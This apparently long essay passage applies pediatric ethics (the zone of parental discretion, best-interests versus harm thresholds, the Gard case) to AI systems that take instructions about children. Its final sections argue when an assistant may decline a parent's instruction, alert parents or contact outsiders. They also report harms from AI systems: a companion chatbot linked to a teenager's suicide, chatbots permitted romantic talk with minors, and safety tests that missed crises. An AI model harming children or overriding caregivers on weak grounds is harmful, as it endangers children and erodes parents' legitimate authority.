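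Stewart notes an exception for the questions about overriding parents, because parents' reasons can help predict how they will respond to being overridden and how their response will affect the child. Parents who refused surgery because they misunderstood the risks may come to accept it after a court order. Parents who think the treatment has damaged their child spiritually may find it much harder to accept.

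Winters's decision tool brings in the parents' reasons earlier. Staff first identify the nature of the disagreement, which they can hardly do without finding out why the parents disagree. Jasmine's parents feared that vitamin K might cause cancer, and they also disliked anything unnatural. Staff can use research results to address the fear of cancer, but not the preference for natural care. They then go through the checklists, followed by a "think list" of more specific questions.

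Gillam and two colleagues discussed parents' reasons in *The Value of Open Deliberation in Clinical Ethics* (2018). A checklist makes a tired group less likely to forget an important question, but open deliberation can help the group notice what is unusual about a particular family, which it may miss if it only works through a list.

### Whether good or bad reasons should move the edge

In *Do Reasons Matter?* (2025), Bryanna Moore and Amy Caruso Brown challenged the usual view. According to Kingsley and Derrington's *Parental Reasons, Ethical Responses* (2025), they argue that reasons can reveal room for compromise, change what counts as a benefit or burden, and expose bias in parents and clinicians. They also argue, more controversially, that a reason can make an unacceptable decision acceptable, or the reverse. The journal published 17 commentaries on the article. The commentators largely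 agreed that staff should find out parents' reasons but disagreed about whether reasons can affect what parents may do.

In one commentary, Acors and Peugh discuss giving GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite, to an overweight child. Some parents might want the drug to help their child do well at sports, and others because they are ashamed of how the child looks. The drug works the same way in both families. Parents who are ashamed may go on criticizing the child's body at home, which is harmful, but refusing the drug would not stop it. Staff should deal with that harm directly, without treating it as evidence that the drug is more dangerous.

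The best argument for letting the edge of the zone depend on parents' reasons comes from the interests of parents and siblings, which are the main grounds for a wide zone. Suppose two couples refuse the same weekly therapy, and their children are equally worse off as a result. One couple has three other children and lives four hours from the hospital. The other lives next door to the hospital and dislikes the therapist. The first couple has a much better justification, and treating the two refusals alike seems to ignore the reason for giving parents discretion at all.

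But the difference between these couples is the burden on the family, and staff can check how far away a family lives without judging anyone's motives. They can also try to reduce the burden, for example by arranging therapy nearer home. The commentator Cavolo points out that poverty can make it impossible for parents to think only of their child's interests. If a family refuses treatment because it can't afford time off work, financial help is a better response than accepting the refusal or going to court.

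Judging motives would also be unfair in practice. The Americans whom Nair and colleagues surveyed were more willing to accept a religious objection than a vegan objection to the same drug for the same baby. Yang (2025), in *The Burden of Articulation*, warns that giving parents' reasons too much weight may disadvantage the people this is meant to protect. A lawyer can usually explain a refusal better than a frightened parent speaking through an interpreter. If parents got more latitude for better explanations, they would also learn which reasons to give.

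Parents' sincere reasons can also result from someone else's deception. In *Respect Without Romanticizing*, Yang, Ishida and colleagues (2025) describe a 12-year-old South Korean boy with a spinal cord injury. A clinical trial was proposed for him, supported by stem cell results that the scientist Hwang Woo-suk had fabricated. The boy gave cells, his mother gave eggs, and his father sat on the committee that approved the study. The parents acted from devotion, and Hwang's project benefited from it. Letting parents accept more risk for their child because they are devoted would make it easier for people like Hwang to exploit them.

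These are good grounds for keeping the edge of the zone where it is and letting parents' reasons affect how staff respond on either side of it. McDougall and Notini left open how hard a doctor may push when a choice is worse for the child but not seriously harmful. A doctor can reasonably press harder when parents refuse because of a factual mistake than when they understand the facts but weigh them differently. Kingsley and Derrington, who are ethics consultants, also find that exploring parents' reasons helps to sort out conflicts without changing the threshold for state intervention.

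### Whether all parents get the same latitude

Turnham and colleagues test this with a 15-year-old mother, M, who has a phobia of needles. Her week-old son shows signs of sepsis. She agrees to an intravenous line and antibiotics, but she finds the process so distressing that she refuses a spinal tap to check for meningitis. If the spinal tap showed no meningitis, he could probably go home after three to five days. Without the test, he needs at least two weeks of antibiotics in hospital, so her refusal may keep him there nine or more days longer. M's mother, who lives with them, wants the baby to have the test.

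Turnham and colleagues argue that M should decide, because she carries out the duties of a parent, she will live with the results, and her relationship with her son is valuable in itself. The grandmother can advise her but not overrule her. They also give M the same latitude as an adult. Minors may generally make choices about their own care unless those choices are harmful, and the zone already bars every parent from making harmful choices for a child. Turnham and colleagues therefore see no need for a narrower zone for young parents.

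Turnham and colleagues argue that it is a double standard to call M too immature to decide because she refuses a test out of fear of needles, when adults may refuse to vaccinate a child on the basis of discredited beliefs. They are right that M's age should not narrow the zone. But staff still have to make sure that she understands the choice, and a panicking parent of any age may not. Knowing her reason can also help staff find a compromise. If she can't bear to watch needles go into her son, she might agree to wait outside while his grandmother stays with him for the test.

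*What's in It for the Kid?* notes that parents of children with severe disabilities may get more latitude than other parents. The five questions can explain part of this without setting a different threshold for these parents. They provide so much of their child's care that a court order could do unusual damage if it exhausts or alienates them, so overriding their decisions will more often fail the overriding test. Many of their choices are also between bad options.

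It would be a mistake to go further and accept greater harm to a child because she is disabled. Holly's choking and hunger are as bad for her as they would be for a girl who can talk. If staff would override another family's refusal of a feeding tube in otherwise similar circumstances, they need to identify something about Holly's care or prospects that justifies treating her differently.

### Who draws the edge

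Pickering objects that parents should judge what is harmful to their child, whereas health professionals or ethics committees essentially set the zone's borders. He calls this paternalistic. Some paternalism is unavoidable, because a limit that parents applied to themselves would not restrain the parents who most need it. But this is only a reason for someone other than the parents to apply the limit, and the hospital in dispute with them is not an obvious choice.

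Alderson makes a similar objection to the diagram of the zone. Its concentric circles suggest a single center that everyone agrees on, but parents, clinicians and children often disagree about what is best. She would prefer partly overlapping circles, one for each perspective. Her diagram can't replace the book's, because it would show who disagrees rather than how bad a choice is for the child. But she is right that the concentric circles hide an important step, in which someone has to decide where a choice belongs on them.

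She thinks the people who decide this may share the doctors' bias. The ethics service exists to help clinicians, and she asks how ethicists who rely on doctors' accounts can understand a family's wishes. She also complains that the book does not mention contact with nurses, but this matters less in practice because nurses can request a consultation, and Gillam said that at least two typically take part in a major meeting. Including nurses gives the group a wider range of professional views but does not add anyone who speaks for the family, and the clinicians who meet the group are the ones who disagree with the parents.

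Professionals influence parents' decisions before any consultation. *'Best interests' in paediatric intensive care*, an empirical study, found that when a child's prognosis was poor and the parents disagreed, clinicians tried to win them over by first rewording the medical plan in more acceptable terms and, if that failed, giving starker explanations. Some parents felt they had no real choice but found the impression of having one reassuring. Kingsley and Derrington have also seen clinicians threaten state intervention in cases well below the threshold that the usual principles require, often without knowing why the parents had decided as they did. Parents who give in to such a threat lose a choice that the zone was supposed to protect, and no committee or judge considers their case.

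Hospitals may also set the zone's boundaries in different places. Bioethics Today's *Best Interest, Harm, God’s Will, Parental Discretion, or Utility* describes a girl with repeated pneumonia, seizures and sepsis whose doctors wanted to stop life support. Her mother strongly disagreed, doctors at another hospital agreed to treat her, and she lived for years. The case shows how much can depend on which doctors are asked, though her survival does not settle whether those years were good for her. The editorial concludes that people mostly agree on the principles but disagree about how to apply them, including where the zone's boundaries lie.

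Hospitals can reduce the risk of bias and still use the five questions. The group could hear from the parents directly, and from the child where possible, before it estimates any harm. Someone with no ties to the treating team could help the family present its case. For a decision that would end a life or lead to court, the hospital could also ask an outside group to answer the questions independently.

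### Whether families do better

Alderson objected in 2017 that the zone's developers gave no evidence that it improves short-term or long-term outcomes for families. The University of Melbourne says the tool aims to balance children's wellbeing with parents' rights, ease the distress that disputes cause doctors and parents, and resolve conflicts while protecting children's health rights. An evaluation could measure distress with questionnaires and count the disputes that go to court. Measuring whether the right children were treated would be much harder, because people disagree about which children should be treated.

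Later work, such as *What's in It for the Kid?* and Bradfield's article on cochlear implants, applies the zone to particular kinds of patients. These applications can show whether its results seem sensible, but not whether families do better after a consultation that uses the five questions than after one that doesn't.

A single hospital would struggle to find out whether the five questions help resolve disputes. Gillam's service handles about 50 consultations a year, but only about one a month is a major group meeting. Suppose half of all disputes normally remain unresolved after such a meeting, and the five questions cut this to 30%. That would be a large improvement, but by a standard calculation, a trial would need about 186 disputes, 93 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 12 a year, that would take more than 15 years, even if every major meeting concerned a dispute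 with parents.

Several hospitals could pool their cases, or researchers could start with a cheaper test. They could give the same written cases to ethics groups at different hospitals, have some use the five questions and others discuss best interests, and compare how often groups using each approach agree. This would test Gillam's observation that groups agree more easily on harm than on best interests, but it would not measure the effect on families.

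## Why English courts have kept the best-interests test

When an English hospital and a child's parents cannot agree, the hospital can ask the High Court to decide, and the judge applies the best-interests standard rather than anything like the zone of parental discretion. Parents can therefore lose even if their choice would not have significantly harmed the child.

By contrast, section 31 of the Children Act 1989 sets a threshold of significant harm for taking a child into care. The harm must result from care worse than one could reasonably expect of a parent, or from the child being beyond parental control. Reformers want a similar threshold for medical treatment.

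### The Charlie Gard appeal

Charlie Gard had a rare mitochondrial disease that had severely damaged his brain. He could not move and needed a ventilator to breathe. His parents raised money to take him to the United States for nucleoside therapy, an experimental treatment meant to restore his cells' energy supply. In April 2017 the High Court declared that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London could lawfully withdraw everything except palliative care. According to the case summary *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates and Others*, nobody had tried the therapy on Charlie's form of the disease, though some patients with a different form had benefited.

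Charlie's parents appealed when he was nine months old. *Alternative treatment for seriously ill child not in his best interests* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2017) explains that they argued the judge had been wrong to rely on best interests alone. They cited the case of Ashya King, whose parents had taken him to Spain for a specialist radiation treatment for cancer. The police arrested Ashya's parents, but nobody opposed them once they had raised the money for treatment in Prague. Charlie's parents argued from this case that a court may stop parents from pursuing a treatment only if the treatment is likely to cause significant harm. They also argued that a hospital had no power to ask a court to block a treatment it did not intend to give.

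The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments in May 2017. Ashya's parents had wanted a treatment that was known to work, whereas the evidence was that the American therapy would only prolong Charlie's suffering. The judges held that the threshold of significant harm applied to care proceedings and that no statute required a hospital to meet it. They added that Charlie's parents, not the hospital, had brought the American therapy into the case.

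In *Involving parents in paediatric clinical ethics committee deliberations*, Brierley, Archard and Cave quote Lord Justice McFarlane's statement that "the sole principle is that the best interests of the child must prevail". He also said that parents' views are likely to be decisive in many cases if other things are equal.

The ruling settled the existing law, but not what the law should be. The comparison with Ashya King is a poor argument against a harm threshold, because a treatment that only prolongs suffering might fail a harm test too. Neefjes (2023), in *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions*, thinks the result for Charlie might have depended on whether the court considered the therapy's side effects alone or added them to the existing burden of ventilation. The combined burden might have crossed the threshold, but the side effects alone perhaps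 would not have.

### The reformers' case

Auckland and Goold proposed in *Parental Rights, Best Interests and Significant Harms* that parents should choose among the available medical options unless their decision carries a "serious risk of significant harm". A court could intervene only in that case, and would then decide what was in the child's best interests. Under this proposal, no judge would consider whether the heel-prick test was better for Jasmine.

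Auckland and Goold are troubled that courts can stop parents from taking a child abroad for treatment, a power the courts confirmed in the cases of Charlie Gard and Alfie Evans, another child on life support. A doctor who declines to treat a child withholds only his own help, but such an order keeps the child from other doctors who are willing to treat. UK Human Rights Blog describes a hypothetical case harder than Charlie's, in which a gene therapy is available in a country with comparable medical and ethical standards but not in Britain. The parents could face an injunction because English doctors disagreed with equally qualified doctors elsewhere.

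Wilkinson and Savulescu also argue that the law should be consistent. In a care case, Mr Justice Hedley said that "society must be willing to tolerate very diverse standards of parenting", including the barely adequate. Parents can therefore feed their child rather badly for years and keep control of the child's meals, yet lose a treatment decision in one hearing if they choose a slightly worse option. Auckland and Goold also appeal to the privacy of family decisions, as discussed earlier.

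### Whether treatment disputes are like child protection

Archard and colleagues reply that child protection cases and treatment disputes differ in what the parents have done and what they stand to lose. Child protection law is meant for parents who never seek treatment for a seriously ill child, or who invent symptoms, as one mother did whose baby spent months in hospital and had many unnecessary procedures. Parents in treatment disputes have brought their child to a hospital, listened to the advice and disagreed with it. Care proceedings can also lead to long-term monitoring of the family or the permanent loss of the child, whereas a ruling on treatment usually leaves the parents in charge of everything else.

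This justifies a lower threshold for ordering a course of antibiotics than for removing a child. It is less persuasive when the order will lead to the child's death, because the parents then lose more than they would in most care proceedings. The parents' conduct also seems to count against a lower threshold. If parents who have neglected their child are entitled to a harm threshold, it is odd to give less protection to parents who sought help and disagreed with it. Archard and colleagues can answer that the judge is protecting the child, not assessing the parents, but that answer would also apply to neglected children.

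Their objection that a harm threshold would force doctors to accuse parents is stronger, and Neefjes found some evidence for it. She examined eight English judgments in which a court considered medical treatment during care proceedings. The local authority has to prove that the threshold is met, so it has a reason to list everything the parents have done wrong. The lists included missed appointments, medical advice the parents had previously ignored, and their mental health and personal history. A judge deciding on best interests examines the parents' reasons but does not need a record of their failings.

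A harm threshold could leave out the parents' failings, as Wilkinson suggested. Dutch and German law focus on the harm and do not judge parents against a standard of reasonable care. But doctors in those countries cannot apply to a court themselves. They have to alert a child protection organization, which then brings the case, and parents may find that at least as accusatory as an English hospital's application.

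### What doctors may lawfully provide

Archard and colleagues also argue that a harm threshold would conflict with doctors' legal duties. The Supreme Court held in *McCulloch* that doctors use their professional judgment to decide which treatments are reasonable alternatives, and the patient then chooses among them. If parents could insist on any treatment that would not cause significant harm, they would be helping to decide which treatments are reasonable.

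Auckland and Goold can avoid much of this conflict, because they would let parents choose from the options available, and English courts do not order doctors to treat against their judgment. The remaining disputes are about treatments that a doctor elsewhere offers but the child's own doctors think unreasonable. Archard and colleagues do not accept that a treatment is reasonable just because a doctor is willing to provide it. They quote a judge's warning in the Isaiah Haastrup case against "scouring the world" for experts who take a different view. This warning is a good reason to examine the foreign doctor's evidence, but it does not show that a court should block the treatment when that evidence is respectable.

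Archard and colleagues' other argument comes from criminal law. Cutting someone open is normally a crime even if the person consents, but the law makes an exception for "proper medical treatment". A body modifier who removed a customer's ear could not rely on the customer's consent, because the procedure was medically unnecessary and no reputable surgeon would have done it. They think the exception covers treatment that a doctor can reasonably consider to be in a child's best interests. An operation that was bad for the child, but not significantly harmful, might fall outside it. A surgeon would therefore get little reassurance from a finding that the operation would cause no significant harm, but would be reassured by a declaration that it was in the child's best interests.

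Courts have seldom had to define proper medical treatment. Archard and colleagues accept that prosecutions would be unlikely and that the argument does not apply when parents refuse treatment or doctors withhold it. The argument is a reason for caution about requests for treatment, such as the father's request for surgery on his daughter's ears, but most of the choices discussed under the zone of parental discretion are refusals.

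### Children who cannot benefit from continued life

The Court of Appeal accepted two practical objections to a harm threshold from the barrister Katie Gollop. She predicted that more cases would come to court, because parents would try to show that inferior treatments would not cause significant harm. She also pointed to guidance from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health that lets doctors limit life-prolonging treatment for children whose condition makes it "difficult or impossible for them to derive benefit from continued life". If such a child cannot suffer, continued treatment may not be a significant harm, and a court applying a harm threshold might have to leave the decision to the parents.

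In one English case, doctors wanted to test whether a child's brainstem had stopped working, which would have meant he was legally dead. His parents refused because they feared the test would injure him further. The doctors thought he had lost the capacity to suffer, so continued intensive care might not have met a harm threshold. Neefjes expects that a threshold could keep similar cases out of court and leave more children on treatment their doctors consider futile.

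Whether this is a defect depends on one's view of the ventilated child in Gillam's example. Anyone who, like Gillam, would accept the parents' wish to continue ventilation will see no need for a judge to overrule similar parents. But people who think doctors should not keep treating a child who gains nothing will want a court to be able to hear the case, which the best-interests test allows.

Judges using best interests do not always side with the doctors. In the case of Tafida Raqeeb, who needed a ventilator but was otherwise stable, the judge found that treatment imposed few burdens and that her minimal awareness was enough for it to continue. Pippa Knight's mother argued that treatment could not harm a child who could not suffer, but the judge counted the daily interventions as burdens. A judge who reasoned the same way under a harm threshold might find that treatment harmed even a child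 who felt nothing.

### Whether a different test would change the results

The barrister Victoria Butler-Cole expects that a harm threshold would make no material difference, because doctors rarely go to court unless they strongly believe that the parents' choice is contrary to their duties to the child. Archard and colleagues quote her prediction that judges would interpret harm broadly so that they could still decide disputes about children who cannot feel pain. If she is right, parents would gain little from a threshold, and the no-benefit objection would be much weaker.

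Birchley is less sure about the effect of a harm threshold, which he thinks might change decisions very little or radically. Doctors could dominate decisions more than they do now, and limited resources might become a more open reason for restricting children's treatment.

He also interviewed clinicians about what best interests meant to them. They said little about harm and much more about what was best for the child, including how to respect the family's wishes while limiting any bad effects on the child. Some of the limits they described, such as pain and suffering, resembled a harm threshold. Archard and colleagues cite the interviews against the claim that clinicians already use a harm threshold in practice. The interviews are only modest evidence against that claim, since clinicians working under a best-interests law would naturally use its vocabulary. A doctor might speak of what is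 best and still go to court only when a child is in serious danger.

Court decisions are a better guide to results. Neefjes compared reported English, Dutch and German cases from 1990 to mid-2022 in which parents and clinicians disagreed about proposed treatment. English judges used best interests, and the Dutch and German courts used a harm threshold. The courts authorized treatment in 30 of 32 cases where it was meant to save the child's life, and in 12 of 14 other cases where parents had refused it. The parents' refusal prevailed in these four:

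| Country and test | What the parents refused | Why the court accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| England, best interests | A liver transplant | The mother opposed it and would have had to stay in England to give demanding care while the father worked abroad |
| Germany, harm | Continued artificial feeding for a four-year-old | She was not expected to regain awareness, and only deep sedation relieved her painful spasms |
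| Germany, harm | A cochlear implant for the child of deaf parents | Learning to speak would have kept the child away from home for many hours, and the court weighed this against being unable to hear |
| Netherlands, harm | A kidney transplant | The child was stable on dialysis, and the operation could wait until the child was able to decide |

By these figures, parents won one of 25 cases in England and three of 21 in the other two countries. The difference could easily be due to chance. German district courts also rarely publish their decisions, so the sample may not be typical. The cases show that both tests usually lead to treatment when the danger is grave, which is to be expected if doctors take only grave disputes to court.

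The comparison is less informative about the reform Auckland and Goold want. If a harm threshold kept weaker cases out of court, parents would win them without a judgment, so a study of judgments would not include them. A threshold might also affect what happens in hospitals, because a doctor who knows that a court could not hear the case has less power to press the parents. Butler-Cole may therefore be right about judgments even if a threshold would change many conversations between doctors and parents.

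How the law defines harm may matter as much as whether it sets a harm threshold. The German court could weigh family life against hearing, but Neefjes thinks a Dutch court might have ordered the cochlear implant, because Dutch law considers only the child's health. In one of the English care cases, parents wanted to tube-feed their child blended ordinary food. The judge followed the doctor's preference for a commercial feed, although there was no good evidence that blended food was worse. A harm threshold gives parents little protection if judges accept a doctor's opinion of what is harmful without much evidence, which is close to what Birchley feared.

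### Attempts at reform and the Nuffield review

After the Gard case, campaigners tried to change the law through proposals known as Charlie's Law. Archard and colleagues list a private member's bill in 2021 and an amendment that Baroness Finlay proposed to the Health and Care Bill. Her amendment would have barred courts from stopping parents who sought disease-modifying treatment, in Britain or abroad. A court could have intervened only if the medical institution was not generally regarded as responsible and reliable, or if the proposal posed a disproportionate risk of significant harm.

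The amendment was narrower than Auckland and Goold's proposal. It could have helped parents who had found a reputable hospital offering a new drug, but not parents who only wanted ventilation to continue. It also addressed part of the objection from professional duty, since doctors who disagreed would not have had to give the treatment. Parliament did not adopt it and instead required the government to arrange a review of why these disputes arise.

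The government commissioned *Disagreements in the care of critically ill children* (2023) from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. The report described the debate over the legal test as inconclusive. Many of the people and organizations the Council heard from thought the best-interests test was largely fit for purpose. The Council noted that parents might find it as painful to hear that they could cause significant harm as to hear that they were acting against their child's best interests. Archard and colleagues, who support keeping the test, read the report as finding no compelling reason to change it.

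The Anscombe Bioethics Centre (2023) called the report's discussion of legal change "extremely thin". It also believes courts act unjustly when they take a decision away from parents without showing that significant harm is likely. The first complaint is fair, because only about two pages of the report cover the legal test. But the government had mainly asked the Council what causes disagreements and how to prevent or resolve them, and the Council's evidence on those questions was much fuller.

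Parents told the Council they had received court papers at night for a hearing the next morning, and that hospitals had taken months to release a child's medical records. The Council recommended that hospitals tell families within three days of deciding to go to court and normally provide records within a week of a request. Means-tested legal aid had become available in August 2023 to parents whose child's hospital applies to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. These measures matter under either test, because parents with one night to prepare will struggle to prove either that their choice is best for the child or that it is not harmful.

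Judges have also asked for better procedure while keeping the best-interests test. In a 2022 case about a kidney transplant for a 17-year-old, Mrs Justice Arbuthnot suggested that an ethics committee should hear from the parents and the clinicians in separate parts of its meeting. Brierley and colleagues report that Great Ormond Street's committee already invites parents to the middle third of its case reviews, and that a survey found no other committee in Britain that regularly did this. The Nuffield Council recommended national guidance on including parents' views.

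The High Court still applied the best-interests test in 2023, when it ruled against invasive treatments that Indi Gregory's parents wanted. It found that the pain would outweigh the benefits. In January 2024, the health minister Lord Markham told the House of Lords that his department was working with other organizations on the Nuffield recommendations and had already taken steps on several of them (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

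## AI systems that defer to parents

Parents can now give instructions about their child to software as well as to doctors. An AI tutor might enforce a study schedule, and a home assistant might remind a child to take medicine. Designers of these systems have to decide when the software should follow a parent whose choice isn't the best one for the child.

No published work appears to apply the zone of parental discretion to AI by name. The closest is *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026), which is about software that would predict what a sick child will want later in life. It discusses Hannah, a 12-year-old modeled on a real British patient, who refuses a heart transplant although she will probably die within months without one. The real girl later accepted the transplant, and at 18 she was glad she had.

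Such a predictor might help doctors estimate whether a child would keep resisting an imposed treatment, which matters for the overriding test. But Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a decision can shape the preferences by which people later judge it. For example, a girl whose father makes her study every evening may come to approve of this because the studying shaped what she values. A system therefore can't identify the best option just by predicting which one the child will later endorse.

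### A tolerance band

One way to adapt the zone is to give the system a tolerance band. The system follows a parent's choice as long as that choice is within a stated distance of the best available option. It departs from the choice only at the harm threshold, as in the hospital tool's harm test. The overriding test still applies to whatever the system would do instead.

Ana, a hypothetical 13-year-old, has type 1 diabetes. Her father tells a home assistant to make her study for two hours every evening, with no games and with hints instead of answers. The system estimates her wellbeing at 80 with shorter sessions and 74 under his plan. With a threshold of 30, a loss of 6 is well within the zone of parental discretion. The system can suggest shorter sessions once and then follow his plan.

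Ana's father then tells the system to stop reminding her to take insulin, because he believes a new diet has cured her. She could die within days without insulin. If that puts her at 5, the loss is 75, and the system should decline.

The second instruction is easy to judge only because he gave his reason. If he had asked the system to stop the reminders without saying why, neither following nor ignoring the instruction would be clearly safe. Ana might have switched to a pump that delivers insulin continuously, in which case stopping the reminders would be harmless and keeping them might lead her to inject insulin she doesn't need. The system should ask him why and, in the meantime, replace the reminder with a message telling Ana to check her insulin plan with her diabetes clinic.

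A usable band therefore needs a margin for error. If the system's estimates can be wrong by 15 points either way, it can follow choices with an estimated loss below 15 and decline those above 45. Between those figures, it should find out more before it acts.

### Declining, alerting and calling outsiders

When there is reason to worry about a child, an AI system can decline a parent's instruction, alert a parent to something the child said, or contact someone outside the family. These acts need different thresholds because mistakes in them cause different harms.

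| Act | Cost of doing it by mistake | A possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a parent's instruction | Usually small, since the parent can often carry it out without the system | A real chance of serious harm, even if well below 50% |
| Alerting a parent | The child loses privacy and may stop confiding in anyone | Acute danger, and a parent who is likely to help |
| Contacting someone outside the family | Possibly police at the door and lasting damage to the family | Serious and imminent danger, confirmed by a person, with no gentler way to protect the child |

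An AI system that declines a parent's request is like a doctor who refuses one. The system still shouldn't decline just because it has a better idea, or the zone of parental discretion would give parents no latitude.

An alert is different because it gives the parent more control, and may go against the child's wishes, rather than overriding the parent. The harm threshold for parents' choices therefore can't determine when to send one, and an older child's own claim to decide matters more here.

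Of the three, contacting outsiders is most like a doctor's call to child protective services. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. In one, a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues consider the software's error ordinary and blame the incident's severity on the fact that nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police acted on it.

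The system should not always try these acts in the same order. Suppose Ana tells it that she is vomiting and has had no insulin for two days. Alerting her father may achieve nothing, because he stopped the insulin himself. The system should tell her to call an ambulance and another adult at once, and should pass the conversation to a person who can call for her.

### When parents should hear what a child said

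The best evidence on alerts comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*. AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, partner or fictional character. The researchers collected 253 conversation logs from 11 users, aged 13 to 21, of the popular companion service Character.AI. Between May and August 2025, they interviewed 26 people in the United States about eight excerpts from the logs. After five pilot interviews with experts, the main study included eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology, each assigned four excerpts.

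The experts generally wanted the system to alert parents only in acute crises, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. They feared that teenagers would stop confiding in a companion that reported on them. For ordinary sadness or loneliness, they preferred that the system offer resources or encourage the teenager to talk to an adult. Many parents also wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and one wanted to be told "even if it's the most minor conversation".

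Parents also often saw danger in a single mention of self-harm, while experts looked at whether such mentions recurred or intensified. A system that waits for a pattern may respond too late to a teenager who mentions a suicide plan once. But danger can also build up across messages that look harmless individually. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona, and they argue that such a relationship can become dangerous without any single message crossing a safety threshold.

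The interviews are better evidence of the two groups' reasons than of how common each view is, because the sample was small and self-selected. Yu and colleagues did not interview teenagers about alerts. They also counted anyone who was both a parent and an expert as an expert, so the disagreement was not simply between people with and without children.

Some arithmetic helps to decide between the two thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million teenage users are in acute crisis in a given month. A detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else:

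correct alerts: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

false alerts: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Only about 8% of the alerts are correct. That is close to Jasmine's 10% risk of sepsis, which was enough to justify antibiotics. Catching a suicidal crisis is usually worth an unnecessary conversation with a worried parent, but catching an argument with a friend is much less so. Parents may also stop reading alerts if they get too many. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Namvarpour et al., 2026), based on interviews with ten American parents, reports that too many notifications can overwhelm parents.

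The experts' threshold is therefore the better default, but the parents are right that a single explicit mention of suicide should be enough to alert someone.

Yu and colleagues would let families adjust the safeguards to their values. They note that experts may welcome a chatbot's support for a teenager's same-gender attraction while conservative parents consider it harmful. The zone of parental discretion can limit these settings too. It would normally allow a parent to restrict romantic role-play, but not to receive an alert revealing a child's sexuality if that parent might become violent.

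### What developers allow parents to control

OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT have stayed closer to the experts' threshold than to the parents'. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that users had to be at least 13 and needed a parent's permission until 18. OpenAI planned to let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and to notify them when it detected "acute distress". According to the health-industry organization HLTH (2025), a specialized team reviews signs of self-harm before OpenAI contacts parents, and the company prefers some false alarms to missing an emergency. OpenAI was working on ways to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and it could not reach the parents.

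In July 2026, OpenAI extended its alerts to parents to cover teenagers whose accounts it bans for violent activity. OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen*, the German edition of its page on parental controls, says the notices are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reports that the company had promised stronger safety measures after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account without telling the Canadian authorities. Alerting a parent would not have answered the criticism that OpenAI did not contact people outside the family.

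Teenagers have some say over ChatGPT's parental controls. They must agree to link their account with a parent's, and the controls and alerts end when they turn 18 (Bonifacic, 2026, *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*). РБК-Україна's *Батьківський контроль у ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian summary of the same guide, reports that teenagers can't change the settings a parent controls while the accounts are linked, and that OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour of a dangerous message.

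Parents can also set quiet hours and switch on Study Mode, which gives hints before answers. Study Mode is much like Ana's father's study plan, and ChatGPT applies it without assessing whether it is best for the child. OpenAI can allow this because it chose the settings in advance and could leave out harmful ones. A fixed set of options is safer than having a system evaluate whatever a parent types, but it can't handle an instruction that nobody anticipated.

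Axios reported that Character.AI introduced similar parental controls in March 2025. Yu and colleagues cite a report from that year that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study disagreed about mild flirting, but a policy like Meta's lets the company decide unless parents can forbid such conversations.

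Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media got two alerts from 450 test prompts, and that OpenAI disputed the findings. The detection rate depends on how many of the prompts called for an alert, but the result is worrying if many of them described a crisis.

Chatbots may fail to send alerts partly because developers often test what the model says instead of whether it detects a child at risk. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) classifies the categories in existing safety tests, many of which concern only the model's output, including a self-harm category in a benchmark designed for minors. A chatbot could pass such a test by answering a suicidal teenager politely and alerting nobody. CHILD USA, another advocacy group, objects that OpenAI's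 controls are easy to get around and, because they are optional, do nothing for a teenager whose parents never link an account.

### What changes outside the hospital

A doctor can examine Holly, watch her eat and ask her parents why they refuse the feeding tube, but a chatbot may have only one person's typed account and may not know whether that person is the parent or the child. *Between Hope and Skepticism*, a paper on AI in the care of chronically ill children, quotes a mother who accepted medication reminders and symptom alerts from AI but for serious choices wanted "a real doctor who can see and understand my child's unique needs".

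The missing information matters less when the system only advises parents. *Is it a Reliable Guide* found that parents commonly filter AI suggestions through what they know of their child. *PACEE* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built on this principle for parents of children aged 3 to 6. It helps parents talk with their child about emotions but leaves the conversation to them. But parents can't use their knowledge of the child to correct the system's mistakes when the system is supposed to be checking the parents.

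In a hospital, uncertainty can widen parents' discretion, because nobody knows how a baby born at 24 weeks will do. When an AI system is uncertain about a teenager, someone else may have the missing information. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) recommends that AI systems behave conservatively when they lack context about a teenager. Ana's clinic knows whether she uses a pump, so a system that doesn't know should ask rather than defer to her father.

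Doctors who remain unsure can call an ethics meeting and eventually go to court. OpenAI's reviewers are a partial substitute, since they can catch a false alarm before it reaches a parent. But they work for the company and have to judge within about an hour, without meeting the family. A system that contacts outsiders should therefore leave any decision about the child to people who can investigate, such as a crisis service or child protection agency.

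An AI system also repeats its mistakes across many families. If one hospital sets its harm threshold badly, few families are affected, and another hospital may set it better. Suppose an AI system handles a million borderline instructions a year and its threshold leads to the wrong decision in 1% of them. That is 10,000 mistakes, all in the same direction if the threshold is simply too high or too low. The developer can correct the threshold everywhere at once, which no hospital can do, but only if someone finds out what happened to the children. The system can't provide that information if it has no further contact with the family.
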